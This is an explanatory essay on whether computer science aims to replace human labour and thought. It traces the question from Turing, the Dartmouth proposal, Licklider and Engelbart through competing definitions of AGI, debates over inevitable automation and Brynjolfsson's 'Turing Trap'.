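# Is the aim of computer science to replace human labour and thought, and how far off is a human-level machine?

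## What the two questions mean

Computer science studies procedures exact enough for a machine to carry out, the machines that run them, and what such procedures can and cannot achieve. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of the field that builds systems to do things people do by thinking, such as translating a letter or planning a delivery route. Since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, people have asked whether the purpose of this work, or at least its natural outcome, is to take over human labour and thought. They have also asked how far the machines of the day are from matching the abilities of a human being.

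Answering one question does not settle the other. Engineers might build a human-level machine while trying only to sell better office software, or they might spend a century trying to replace people and fail. We can measure how far off a human-level machine is once someone has decided what to measure, but the aim of computer science depends partly on why people build machines, which we can't learn by testing the machines.

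### Three claims about purpose

The claim that computer science aims to replace people can mean that its practitioners intend to do so, that computing will replace people whatever anyone intends, or that replacement would be good and the field ought to pursue it. The writings of founders and companies are evidence of what practitioners intend. Whether computing will replace people depends on economics and on the limits of machines. The moral claim needs an argument about how people should live, and facts about computers supply only part of that argument.

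A person can hold one of these views and reject the rest. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) expected computers to equal and then surpass human brains, at the same cost, within a few decades. He warned that replacing brains with computers would end in a war machine that runs itself and obeys orders without delay or resistance, and he called for arms control.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, states its aim in its 2018 Charter, which commits it to trying to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But a company can build a machine that outperforms people without wanting employers to dismiss them. The Charter is also not evidence about the aims of the many computer scientists who work on databases or network protocols.

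The claim that a trend was inevitable also needs its own support, beyond evidence that the trend exists. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) treat today's AI products as the outcome of particular business models, design choices and political priorities, which could have been different. They assume this more than they prove it, but the claim of inevitability needs proof just as much.

### One machine for any written procedure

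The worry about replacement is stronger for computers than for looms or cranes because a computer isn't built for one particular job. Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, explained why in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

Turing's imaginary machine works on a long tape divided into squares, each with room for one symbol. It reads one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes there and where it goes next. A table for adding one to a binary number (a number written only in 0s and 1s) needs just two rules. The machine starts at the right-hand end of the number. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

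The table is itself a piece of text, so somebody can write it on a tape too. Turing discovered that one machine can read the table of any other machine and carry out that machine's operations. Every ordinary computer is a practical version of this universal machine. Turing wrote that "a single one will suffice", and that the office work of programming replaces the engineering of a new device for each job. He added that a person with paper, pencil, rubber and strict discipline is in effect a universal machine too. A clerk following written rules and a computer running a program are doing the same kind of thing, so computing has been connected to human work from the start.

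Universality has two limits. First, the theory allows unlimited time and memory, which real machines lack. Turing estimated that if light must travel a centimetre between steps, and nobody will wait more than a hundred years for an answer, a job can have at most about 10<sup>20</sup> steps. The machine then running at Manchester could store about 1,100 binary digits. Second, universality covers only procedures that people can write as exact steps, and it doesn't establish how much of human thinking can be written that way.

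### Automation and augmentation

Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a person. An automatic telephone exchange, for example, connects calls that operators once put through by hand. Augmentation means that a machine helps a person do a task better or do something new. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) gives the example of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Goertzel finds that the model does nothing he could not do alone, but it works faster, so he gets more done.

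Whether a machine augments or automates work depends on whose work one considers. If Goertzel would otherwise have hired an assistant, his use of Astra augments his work and automates the assistant's task. Gubrud described both effects in 1997, writing that information technology multiplied what engineers and planners could do and that computers had already replaced brains in many lines of work.

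### Trained systems, and the words for them

Traditional programming requires someone to write down every rule. This works well for payroll, where the rules already exist on paper, but poorly for recognising faces, because people who do it easily cannot state the rules they follow.

Engineers build today's leading AI systems differently, starting with a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units whose connections have adjustable strengths. To make a large language model, they feed the network very large amounts of text, and often images and sound. A training program has the network predict the next word of a passage, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the strengths slightly to make that word more probable. After enough repetitions, the network can answer questions and carry out tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that next-word prediction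 is special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

A universal machine can still do all of this, because the training method is a written procedure that an ordinary computer runs. But nobody wrote the rules that the finished network follows, so its makers have to test it to find out what it can do. Turing foresaw something close to this. He proposed starting with a machine of very little ability and changing it through "appropriate interference, mimicking education". He answered the objection that such a machine would only reflect its maker's intelligence by saying that a teacher does not get the credit for a pupil's discoveries or expect to foresee them in detail.

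In writing about AI systems, the *model* is the trained network itself. An *agent* is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to reach a goal. The *harness* is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare systems.

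A model's test score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to the test and to any tools. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a specialised harness that rival developers could not use. With the benchmark's neutral harness, the same model scored 62.7%. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. They admit the awkward result that the same model could count as more intelligent when given better tools.

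### Copying a brain and matching what it does

A machine could reach human level by copying how a brain works or by producing the same results in some other way. Turing considered both in 1948, along with a third project that readers easily confuse with copying a brain.

That third project was to take "a man as a whole" and replace every part of him with machinery, including television cameras for eyes, microphones for ears, wheels, mechanical hands and some kind of electronic brain. Engineers could already imitate any small part of a person, which Turing took as a strong reason to believe that thinking machines were possible. The whole machine would be immense, however. To learn for itself, it would have to roam the countryside, seriously endangering ordinary citizens, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to make a thinking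 machine, but too slow and impracticable.

His separate remark about copying concerns nerves. He thought engineers could build fairly accurate electrical models of them, but saw little point in it, just as there would be little point in putting a lot of work into cars that walk on legs when wheels are available. Electronic circuits could already carry and store information, which he took to be the essential properties of a nerve. Nerves were far more compact and used far less energy, but circuits were faster, possibly by enough to outweigh those advantages.

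Turing chose a "brain" more or less without a body, and proposed to try it on games such as chess, learning and translating languages, codebreaking and mathematics. Most AI research since then has also aimed at results rather than at copying humans. Whole brain emulation still takes the copying approach, attempting to reproduce a particular brain's activity from a map of its cells and connections.

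Researchers who define human-level AI mostly do so by what a machine can do, whether or not it works like a brain. Gubrud wrote that advanced systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious, so long as people can use them "to replace human brains in tasks". Burnell and colleagues likewise judge a system by what it accomplishes, regardless of how. On that view, our ignorance about the brain does not prove that a human-level machine is far off.

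### Which humans, and which tasks

A machine that matches people in all areas is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Burnell and colleagues recount that Gubrud was the first to use the term. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase in 2001 for a book title. AGI has since been given conflicting definitions, so when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that it had arrived or was close, there was no single definition to check the claim against.

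Gubrud used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can be used in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, while the company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

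In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI without reference to the economy, as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories, and give each a tenth of the total score. An AI must score 100% to count as AGI. They exclude physical skill and specialised professional know-how, and they say that the score does not directly predict automation. They use the term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, so well and so cheaply that human labour becomes economically obsolete. Someone can therefore believe that AGI is near without believing that employment is about to end.

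A hypothetical system keeps accounts, writes software, drafts contracts, reads X-rays, and steers lorries and warehouse robots. It works unsupervised and does these and similar jobs, which together make up most of the paid work in the economy, better than the people who do them now. But its model stores nothing new after training. The software that runs the model loads a file of notes each morning, and without that file the system would have no record of the previous day.

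This system is AGI by the Charter's wording but not by the cognitive definition. It scores nothing for long-term memory storage, so it can reach 90% at most, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe such a system as suffering from "a form of 'amnesia'". Whether it meets Gubrud's definition depends on whether notes count as acquiring knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a machine without long-term memory could do most paid work, at least where tasks build on days or weeks of earlier experience. If they are right, the Charter's definition and the cognitive one may agree more often in practice, but only experience with real jobs can show that.

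Like "work", "human" has no settled meaning, since a machine might be compared with a median adult or with the best surgeon alive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists two further thresholds: "high-level machine intelligence", which is common in surveys of experts, and the stricter "top-human-expert-dominating AI".

| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks |
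|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | The human brain | Any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence |
| OpenAI's Charter | Humans, not further specified | Most economically valuable work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities, no physical skills |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | Ten cognitive faculties |
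| High-level machine intelligence | A typical human | Most human professions |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | The best human professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

Some critics would stop using humans as the standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls "human-level" a sociological comparison, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that there is no fixed reference point. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general, and that the economic definition covers only tasks that have a price. These are fair objections to "human-level" as a theoretical property, but they are weaker against a stated comparison that testers can check, such as whether a system beats the median of a particular group of adults on a particular set of tasks.

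Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that only a definition by task performance supported the claim. Definitions by psychological profile and by efficiency in learning new skills did not. He could not reach a verdict on the economic definition, because that would require evidence of machines actually replacing people at work. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement.

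## What computing's founders, textbooks and companies say it is for

In 1947 a "computer" was usually a person who did long calculations by hand for an observatory, a laboratory or a government office. Alan Turing considered these workers in a talk to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February that year, later published as *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*. He had designed the engine, or ACE, for the National Physical Laboratory, and engineers had barely begun to build it.

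### Turing's masters and servants

Turing expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 human computers and large-scale calculation by hand to die out. People would still do small calculations, such as putting values into a formula, but the machine would do anything that took a person days. Customers could control a distant ACE with a telephone line and a few hundred pounds' worth of equipment.

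Turing said that most of the ACE's work would be problems too large for anybody to have attempted by hand, and he did not give the saving of 10,000 wages as the reason for building it. These problems would create a demand for able mathematicians to put them into a usable form. The laboratory would also need analysts to prove how large the error in a long calculation might grow, because the ACE lacked the common sense by which a person can usually tell how accurate an answer is. Turing considered having the machine repeat a job several times with its rounding varied at random, a method he thought could "help the analyst, not replace him".

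Turing divided the people around the ACE into masters, the programmers who would write its instruction tables, and servants, who would feed it cards, repair it and collect data for it. In time, he said, the machine would take over from both. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. A device that could trace a curve, for example, would do the work of the "girls" who read values off a graph and punched them on cards. The masters could be replaced because, once any technique became routine, someone could write a table that let the machine carry it out alone.

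Turing thought the masters might refuse to let this happen. If they did, they would surround their work with mystery and make excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a "dangerous" suggestion. He called this reaction "a very real danger".

The joke suggests that Turing had little sympathy for the programmers, since he worried that they would obstruct automation, not that they would lose their jobs. Still, he was predicting what machines would be able to take over, and he didn't argue that anyone ought to hand the work to them. There is also a gap in his reasoning, because if machines can take over a technique only after it has become routine, people who keep inventing techniques will stay ahead unless machines learn to invent them too. Turing thought they might. He told the mathematicians that designers intended "in the first instance" to treat computers as slaves, giving them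 only jobs that someone had thought out in detail, and he asked whether people must always use them that way. He expected machines to do more and more of the mathematics, and people to become more interested in the philosophical question of what can be done in principle.

### The Dartmouth conjecture

Eight years later, four researchers made imitating intelligence a research programme and called it "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), they proposed that ten people spend two months on it at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth, and Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard. Nathaniel Rochester had designed a computer at IBM, and Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded information theory.

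"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) is based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described that a machine can be ...". Turing had already described a universal machine that could carry out any procedure specified precisely enough, so the open question was whether people could describe all of intelligence that precisely.

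Other scientists of the period had been more careful. *To Produce and Serve* (2023), an anonymous manuscript on the history of computing, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage at the Macy Conferences, held between 1946 and 1953 on control and communication in machines and living things. Savage said the group's problem was to find out whether people do anything "that can be precisely stated" but that a machine cannot do. Unlike the Dartmouth conjecture, this left room for human activities that nobody can state precisely.

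The proposal lists seven topics, including getting a computer to use language, arranging artificial neurons so that they form concepts, and building machines that improve themselves. The four men suggested that creative thinking might differ from merely competent thinking by including some randomness, guided by intuition. They blamed slow progress less on the machines of 1955 than on their own inability to write programs that made full use of them. They hoped for a significant advance on at least one topic within the summer.

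The Dartmouth proposal is good evidence that AI's founders wanted machines with the full range of human mental abilities, but weak evidence about whether they wanted those machines to replace people. The group wanted machines to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", which can suggest replacement, and Rochester's biographical note mentions his work on getting machines to do tasks that only people had been able to do. But a machine that can solve a problem may do so in place of a person or at that person's request, and the proposal doesn't discuss employment or wages, so we can't tell which the group expected. McCarthy later recalled, in a passage that *To Produce and Serve* also quotes, that the group wanted to get away from studying human behaviour and to treat the computer "as a tool for solving certain classes of problems". He was writing long after the event and in defence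 of his field, so he may have remembered the group's aims as clearer than they were.

### Partnership as the aim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain in most of the functions we consider its own. He conceded the distant future to machines to avoid arguing with enthusiasts for AI. He planned for the "fairly long interim" before then, when he expected people and computers to make the main intellectual advances together.

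Licklider took his timetable from an Air Force study group, which estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in human intellectual history.

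Licklider's case for partnership started from a small study of his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he kept track of what he did in the hours he counted as work, and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but each experimenter had defined the ratio of speech to noise differently. He spent several hours converting their figures to a common form, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he chose what to work on largely by how much clerical labour it would take.

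Licklider admitted that watching only himself for a few months produced thin evidence, but what he saw explains how he divided the work between people and computers. People would set goals, ask questions, form hypotheses, judge results and handle the rare cases that no program covered. Computers would convert hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. To be useful, the computer had to answer quickly. Licklider imagined a commander whose battle is over before his results arrive, because he describes his problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow and next week receives a twenty-foot sheet of paper suggesting a tactic that still needs to be simulated.

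Licklider distinguished this partnership from an arrangement he disliked in some large control systems of his day. Their designers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left human operators to do the parts that proved too hard. The people in such a system, he wrote, "are there more to help than to be helped". People still work under both arrangements, so counting jobs would not reveal which one an employer had adopted.

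His partnership would also have replaced some people's work. He had spent some of the hours in his diary teaching an assistant how to plot graphs, which the computer he wanted would do itself. He also qualified his promise that people would set the goals with the words "at least in the early years".

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined his aim in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) as increasing a person's capability "to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and to find solutions. He meant the problems of diplomats, lawyers, scientists and designers, whether these lasted twenty minutes or twenty years. He thought the complexity of humanity's problems was growing faster than its population or its output, and that people needed better ways to deal with them.

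Engelbart thought it unlikely that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. People already extend their native abilities through tools, language, training and working methods, and he wanted to improve all four together. A computer would be only one part of this system and would do little good unless its users also learned new ways of thinking and working.

His main illustration was an architect who designs a building on a screen three feet across. The architect draws an excavation and sees it in the hillside. He specifies floors and walls, asks for catalogue information, and changes his mind. When he checks whether the windows will dazzle drivers on the road above, the computer works out that one will, between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings. He then follows each future occupant through the day to see how the doors swing and where the corridors will get crowded. The architect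 makes all the decisions, and the computer lets him examine more possibilities than he could hope to on paper.

Engelbart called the computer in this scene the architect's "clerk", but he did not discuss what would happen to human clerks, or to the people who redrew plans whenever an architect changed them. He also did not claim that augmentation would protect anyone's job. Still, Licklider and Engelbart show that prominent figures in computing had a serious alternative to full automation by the early 1960s, and that one of them held it while expecting machines to surpass the brain.

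### How computer scientists define their field

The people who set up the first university computer science departments had trouble deciding what the subject was. George Forsythe, who founded Stanford's department, reported in *What to Do Till the Computer Scientist Comes* (Forsythe, 1967) that "What is computer science anyway?" was a favourite topic at department meetings, with "less than total agreement" on the answer.

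That same year, Allen Newell, Alan Perlis and Herbert Simon wrote in a letter to the journal *Science* that computer science is the study of computers, just as botany is the study of plants. Steve Jenkin (2024) reproduces the letter in *History of US computing leading to 1968 NATO Conference on Software Engineering*. By "computers" they meant the hardware together with its programs and everything that goes with them. They also answered six objections. One was that a computer is only an instrument, like a thermometer, and they replied that its behaviour is so new and complex that no other science covers it. Another was about whether computers belong to science or engineering, and they said computers belong to both.

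Their definition gives computing no purpose beyond understanding, just as botany aims to understand plants rather than replace them. Simon also predicted in the 1960s that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he did not make that part of the definition.

Newell and Simon returned to the purpose of computing in their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honour of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In the lecture (reprinted in the University at Buffalo's *Required Readings for CSE/PHI 4/584*, 2007), they agreed that people build computers to carry out society's economic tasks. But they said that scientists also build them to discover new phenomena, and complained that the public often overlooked this. They argued that each new machine or program is an experiment, because building it is a way of asking a question about nature, and its behaviour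 gives clues to an answer.

Newell and Simon's lecture is poor evidence that computing has no interest in replacing thought. They called intelligent action a primary question for all of computer science, and they described programmers across the field, not only in AI, as trying to turn computers into "our agents", able to cope unaided with everything the natural world presents.

Minsky, of the Dartmouth group, took a broader view of computer science. In a piece published by Edge, a website for essays by scientists, he described it as a collection of ways "to describe and think about complicated systems", including minds, rather than the science of what computers do. He gave memory as an example. In old theories, knowledge was like facts in a box, whereas computer science offers dozens of ways to store it, such as if-then rules, networks of linked fragments or small programs. Minsky also complained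 that he had never heard a brain scientist discuss the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, in terms of a cache, the fast memory where ordinary computers keep recently used items. On this view, a program that fails at a human task can still serve its purpose if the failure teaches us something about how minds work.

Forsythe's own formula, "What can be automated?", has lasted best. In a 1968 address, he called it one of the most inspiring philosophical and practical questions of contemporary civilisation, according to Knuth's *George Forsythe and the Development of Computer Science* (1972). Two decades later, an ACM task force chaired by Peter Denning used almost the same words in *Computing as a Discipline* (1989). The task force defined computing as the systematic study of procedures that describe and transform information, and wrote that the question underlying all of it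 is "What can be (efficiently) automated?"

A delivery route shows why the word in brackets matters. Suppose a driver wants the shortest round trip through 25 towns. The obvious procedure compares every possible order. With the starting town fixed and each route counted in only one direction, there are 24!/2 orders, or about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is some three thousand times Turing's ceiling of 10<sup>20</sup> steps for any practical job. A better procedure builds the trip up gradually. For each group of towns, and each town where the driver might finish that group, it keeps only the shortest route. It needs roughly 25<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>25</sup> steps, about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup>, which a laptop can manage in minutes. The task and the machine are the same in both cases, but somebody had to find the procedure that makes automation practical.

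Asking what can be automated is therefore different from trying to automate everything. Sometimes the answer is that a task can't be automated. Turing told his audience in 1947 that for certain systems of logic no machine can sort all the provable formulas from the unprovable ones, and computer scientists count a proof of that sort as a success. Showing that a procedure exists also doesn't settle whether anyone should use it, just as a toxicologist can study which substances are poisonous without wanting to poison anyone. And much of what computers do replaces no one because it is work that nobody was doing before, including most of the work that Turing planned for the ACE.

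The comparison with toxicology is imperfect, though, because computer scientists often answer Forsythe's question by writing a program that does the task, which an employer can then use. As long as they study what can be automated, they will keep producing the means to automate it, whatever they intend.

Denning and colleagues described the products of computing mostly as help for people. They wrote that the field tends to study "computational aids that support people" who work with information, such as software for designing circuits and programs that help to prove theorems. They divided the subject into nine areas, including one for AI and robotics and another for communication between people and computers. *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, the latest guidelines from the ACM and its partner societies, has seventeen areas, again including one for AI, as well as one for society, ethics and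 the profession.

### Who pays for the work

*To Produce and Serve* argues that money matters more than definitions and lectures in computing as a whole, though these may be sincere. It defines computer science as the efficient automation of precisely defined tasks, and finds the same idea in the Macy Conferences and in the writing of Jeannette Wing, a former Microsoft vice-president, who called computing "the automation of abstractions". A machine for such tasks makes its owner more productive, and it is compliant because it does only what its instructions specify. According to the manuscript, the field has consistently favoured efficiency, productivity and compliance because these suit the firms and governments that pay for it.

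There is plenty of evidence that those patrons shaped the subject. Norbert Wiener developed his ideas about cybernetics, the science of control, while trying to predict the flight of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. The Pentagon's research agency gave nearly all its early AI grants to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford. Knuth recalled that IBM gave universities about 100 computers in the 1950s on condition that they teach programming. He said this was apparently how computing courses got started, and those courses gave Forsythe and his colleagues a subject to build a department around.

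The argument is weak where it infers the purpose of the research from who funded it. The Air Force paid for Engelbart's report on augmenting human intellect, whose cover carries the contract number. Licklider later directed computing research for the Pentagon's agency, and Jenkin describes him and his successors as putting millions into university groups in the 1960s. The military thus funded both AI and the main alternative to it, so its funding does not show whether a project's designers meant to replace the user or to help him.

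A second difficulty is that "efficiency" has two meanings. For a computer scientist, an efficient procedure uses few steps or little memory, like the better method for the 25 towns. An employer may mean that the same work needs fewer staff. *To Produce and Serve* moves from the first meaning to the second with little argument. The two often go together, but a faster way to search a library catalogue can help readers find more books without replacing the librarian.

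The claim about compliance has held up worst. Turing agreed in 1947 that a computer that departs from its instructions has simply made a mistake, but he pointed out that if the instructions can alter themselves, the machine may do something valuable that nobody foresaw. The same is true of today's neural networks, whose rules nobody wrote. Language models routinely write new sentences, yet *To Produce and Serve* treats ChatGPT as a machine that does exactly what it is told and says it will never write a sentence unlike any it has seen.

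The manuscript also relies on selected quotations and does not count research papers or grants, which might show how common these values are. To explain parts of the field with other priorities, such as the study of how people use computers, it argues that we must assume firms and agencies do not fund work against their own interests. Under that rule, almost any funded project would confirm the theory. A narrower claim is still quite plausible, namely that people with money have had a large say in which tasks computer scientists worked on. The manuscript's own conclusion is closer to this claim than to a theory of replacement. It says that computers do more to redistribute towards people who already have privilege than to automate.

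### What AI companies and their researchers say

Some people in the field say outright that the aim is replacement. In the University of Auckland's *AI for everyone and the end of work as we know it*, Michael Witbrock, a professor who launched a laboratory for general-purpose AI in New Zealand, said that people who expect new jobs to replace the old ones misunderstand the goal of AI. He said researchers want to automate all mental tasks, including those of professors, and that "the purpose of AI is to teach computers to do what we do". He did not think this need be a disaster, provided that societies learn to value people for themselves and not for their usefulness. He was speaking of AI, not of computing as a whole.

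Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025, went as far as Witbrock and made replacing human labour its business. At the launch, its founders said they wanted to make it possible to automate the whole economy by building simulated workplaces where AI developers could train and test their systems. They have also argued that such automation is inevitable.

The large AI developers state their missions more broadly. OpenAI says it wants AGI to benefit everyone. DeepMind's founders used to describe their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Google DeepMind has since described its mission as building AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. Anthropic has described its mission as helping the world make the transition to transformative AI safely. A company could pursue any of these missions by selling tools to workers or by selling products that replace them.

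OpenAI's definition of AGI is more revealing than its mission, because it compares machines with people at paid work. *To Produce and Serve* quotes a 2019 version of the definition and reads it as explicit praise for economic productivity. That reading goes too far, since a company can measure a machine by a standard without making the standard its goal. But the choice of standard affects what buyers can easily compare. James Watt rated his steam engines in horsepower so that customers could compare an engine with the horses they already kept. Rating AI systems against paid work similarly makes it easy for employers to compare them with their staff.

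Mission statements are weak evidence even about the companies that publish them. Executives write them for investors, recruits, regulators and the public all at once, so they tend to choose wording that few people could object to. What a company builds, whom it sells to and what its customers do with the product are better evidence. The Dartmouth proposal should also be read with caution because it was a request for support, which gave the researchers reason to promise a great deal. Stafford Beer, a leading figure in cybernetics, later dismissed "artificial intelligence" as "a con trick" for raising money from the Pentagon, but he had a rival field to defend and may have been biased too.

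No one has had the authority to set a purpose for computer science as a whole. In 1965, when Forsythe was president of the Association for Computing Machinery, its members voted on whether to rename it the Association for Computing and Information Sciences. Forsythe thought the new name described the members and their work much more clearly. They supported it by 3,794 votes to 2,203, but this was 63 per cent, short of the two-thirds the rules required. Knuth voted against the change, although he greatly admired Forsythe.

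## Arguments over whether computing must end in full automation

Even if nobody can set a purpose for computing, competition between firms might determine its outcome. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper machines can undercut a firm that keeps them, and the second firm must then do the same or close. If this process runs to its end, the result will be the same whether computing's founders wanted machines to serve people, work with them or replace them.

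### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that the choice between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them is a false one, because somebody will build the agents anyway. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy.

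Barnett and colleagues first argue that inventions arrive soon after they become possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids and currency.

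Their other premise is about competition, and they illustrate it with cleaning. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of cleaners. A manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same applies to virtually every job, and that any country that refused such machines would quickly fall behind. They accept that AI will augment workers for a while, but they think this is only because its abilities are still limited.

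The history of simultaneous invention supports less than they claim. It shows that Hall could not have prevented cheap aluminium by abandoning his work, because Héroult would have produced it. It doesn't show what happens when nearly everyone has a reason to hold back, and a list of inventions made twice can't include those that nobody pursued. A society can also have an invention without using it widely. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but their societies, which had no draught animals, did not build carts.

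### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues anticipate two counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say countries could restrict nuclear power without losing much because coal and gas do much the same job at a similar price. They think cloning looks like a real exception, but it would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and it became feasible only about a generation ago. They consider nuclear weapons a fairer test because nothing can replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They also cite controls that failed, such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and the American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s.

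Nuclear weapons are an awkward example for those who argue that full automation is inevitable. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have them, although many others have the necessary industry. Some of the others rely on an ally's weapons, which explains part of the restraint. But one determined country can build a weapon, whereas human labour becomes obsolete only if employers almost everywhere adopt the machines.

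Researchers have looked for more cases of restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which it values at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. Its author, Maas, has collected about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more analysis. Some may simply have been too expensive or not worked well.

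Geoengineering also lacks the private benefit that matters most to the Mechanize argument. A country that cools the planet pays for it and shares the benefit with everyone, whereas a firm that automates keeps much of the saving. So these cases count against the broad claim that humanity builds whatever it can, but they do little to weaken the narrower claim that people rarely give up a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage.

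The narrower claim still requires the machine to be cheaper than a person, as well as able to do the task. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do, such as inspecting goods. The analysis estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Costs may fall faster than that.

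Drago (2025) replies directly to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, rejecting total determinism and arguing that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Barnett and colleagues partly concede this by accepting that regulation can cause delay. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which would be pointless if timing didn't matter. Believing that full automation is inevitable may also help bring it about, because an engineer who thinks refusal is useless has one less reason to refuse. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

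### The Turing Trap

Like Mechanize, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) thinks markets push towards replacing human labour, but in *The Turing Trap* he argues that governments can change the incentives. The name comes from Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson is concerned about machines that copy what people already do.

The argument starts with the bargaining power of an employee who knows something her firm needs. She can ask for better pay and a say in decisions because she might leave and take the knowledge with her. No one can know more than a small fraction of what it takes to run even a medium-sized business, so this power has been spread among many people. Once the knowledge is in software, the company can own and copy it, and loses little when the employee leaves.

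A government could still tax the owners and share out the proceeds. But people living on those payments would have little power to keep them if the owners wanted to stop paying. Wealth also brings political influence, which the owners could use to keep things as they are. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because the people who lose power also lose the means to get it back. He compares it with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the bargain.

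Brynjolfsson also thinks replacing people wastes much of what machines could do. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, from herding sheep to chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have had leisure and as many clay pots as they wanted, but their living standards and health would have been far below ours, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. He cites research showing that 60 per cent of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. He also points out that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and that employers pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel.

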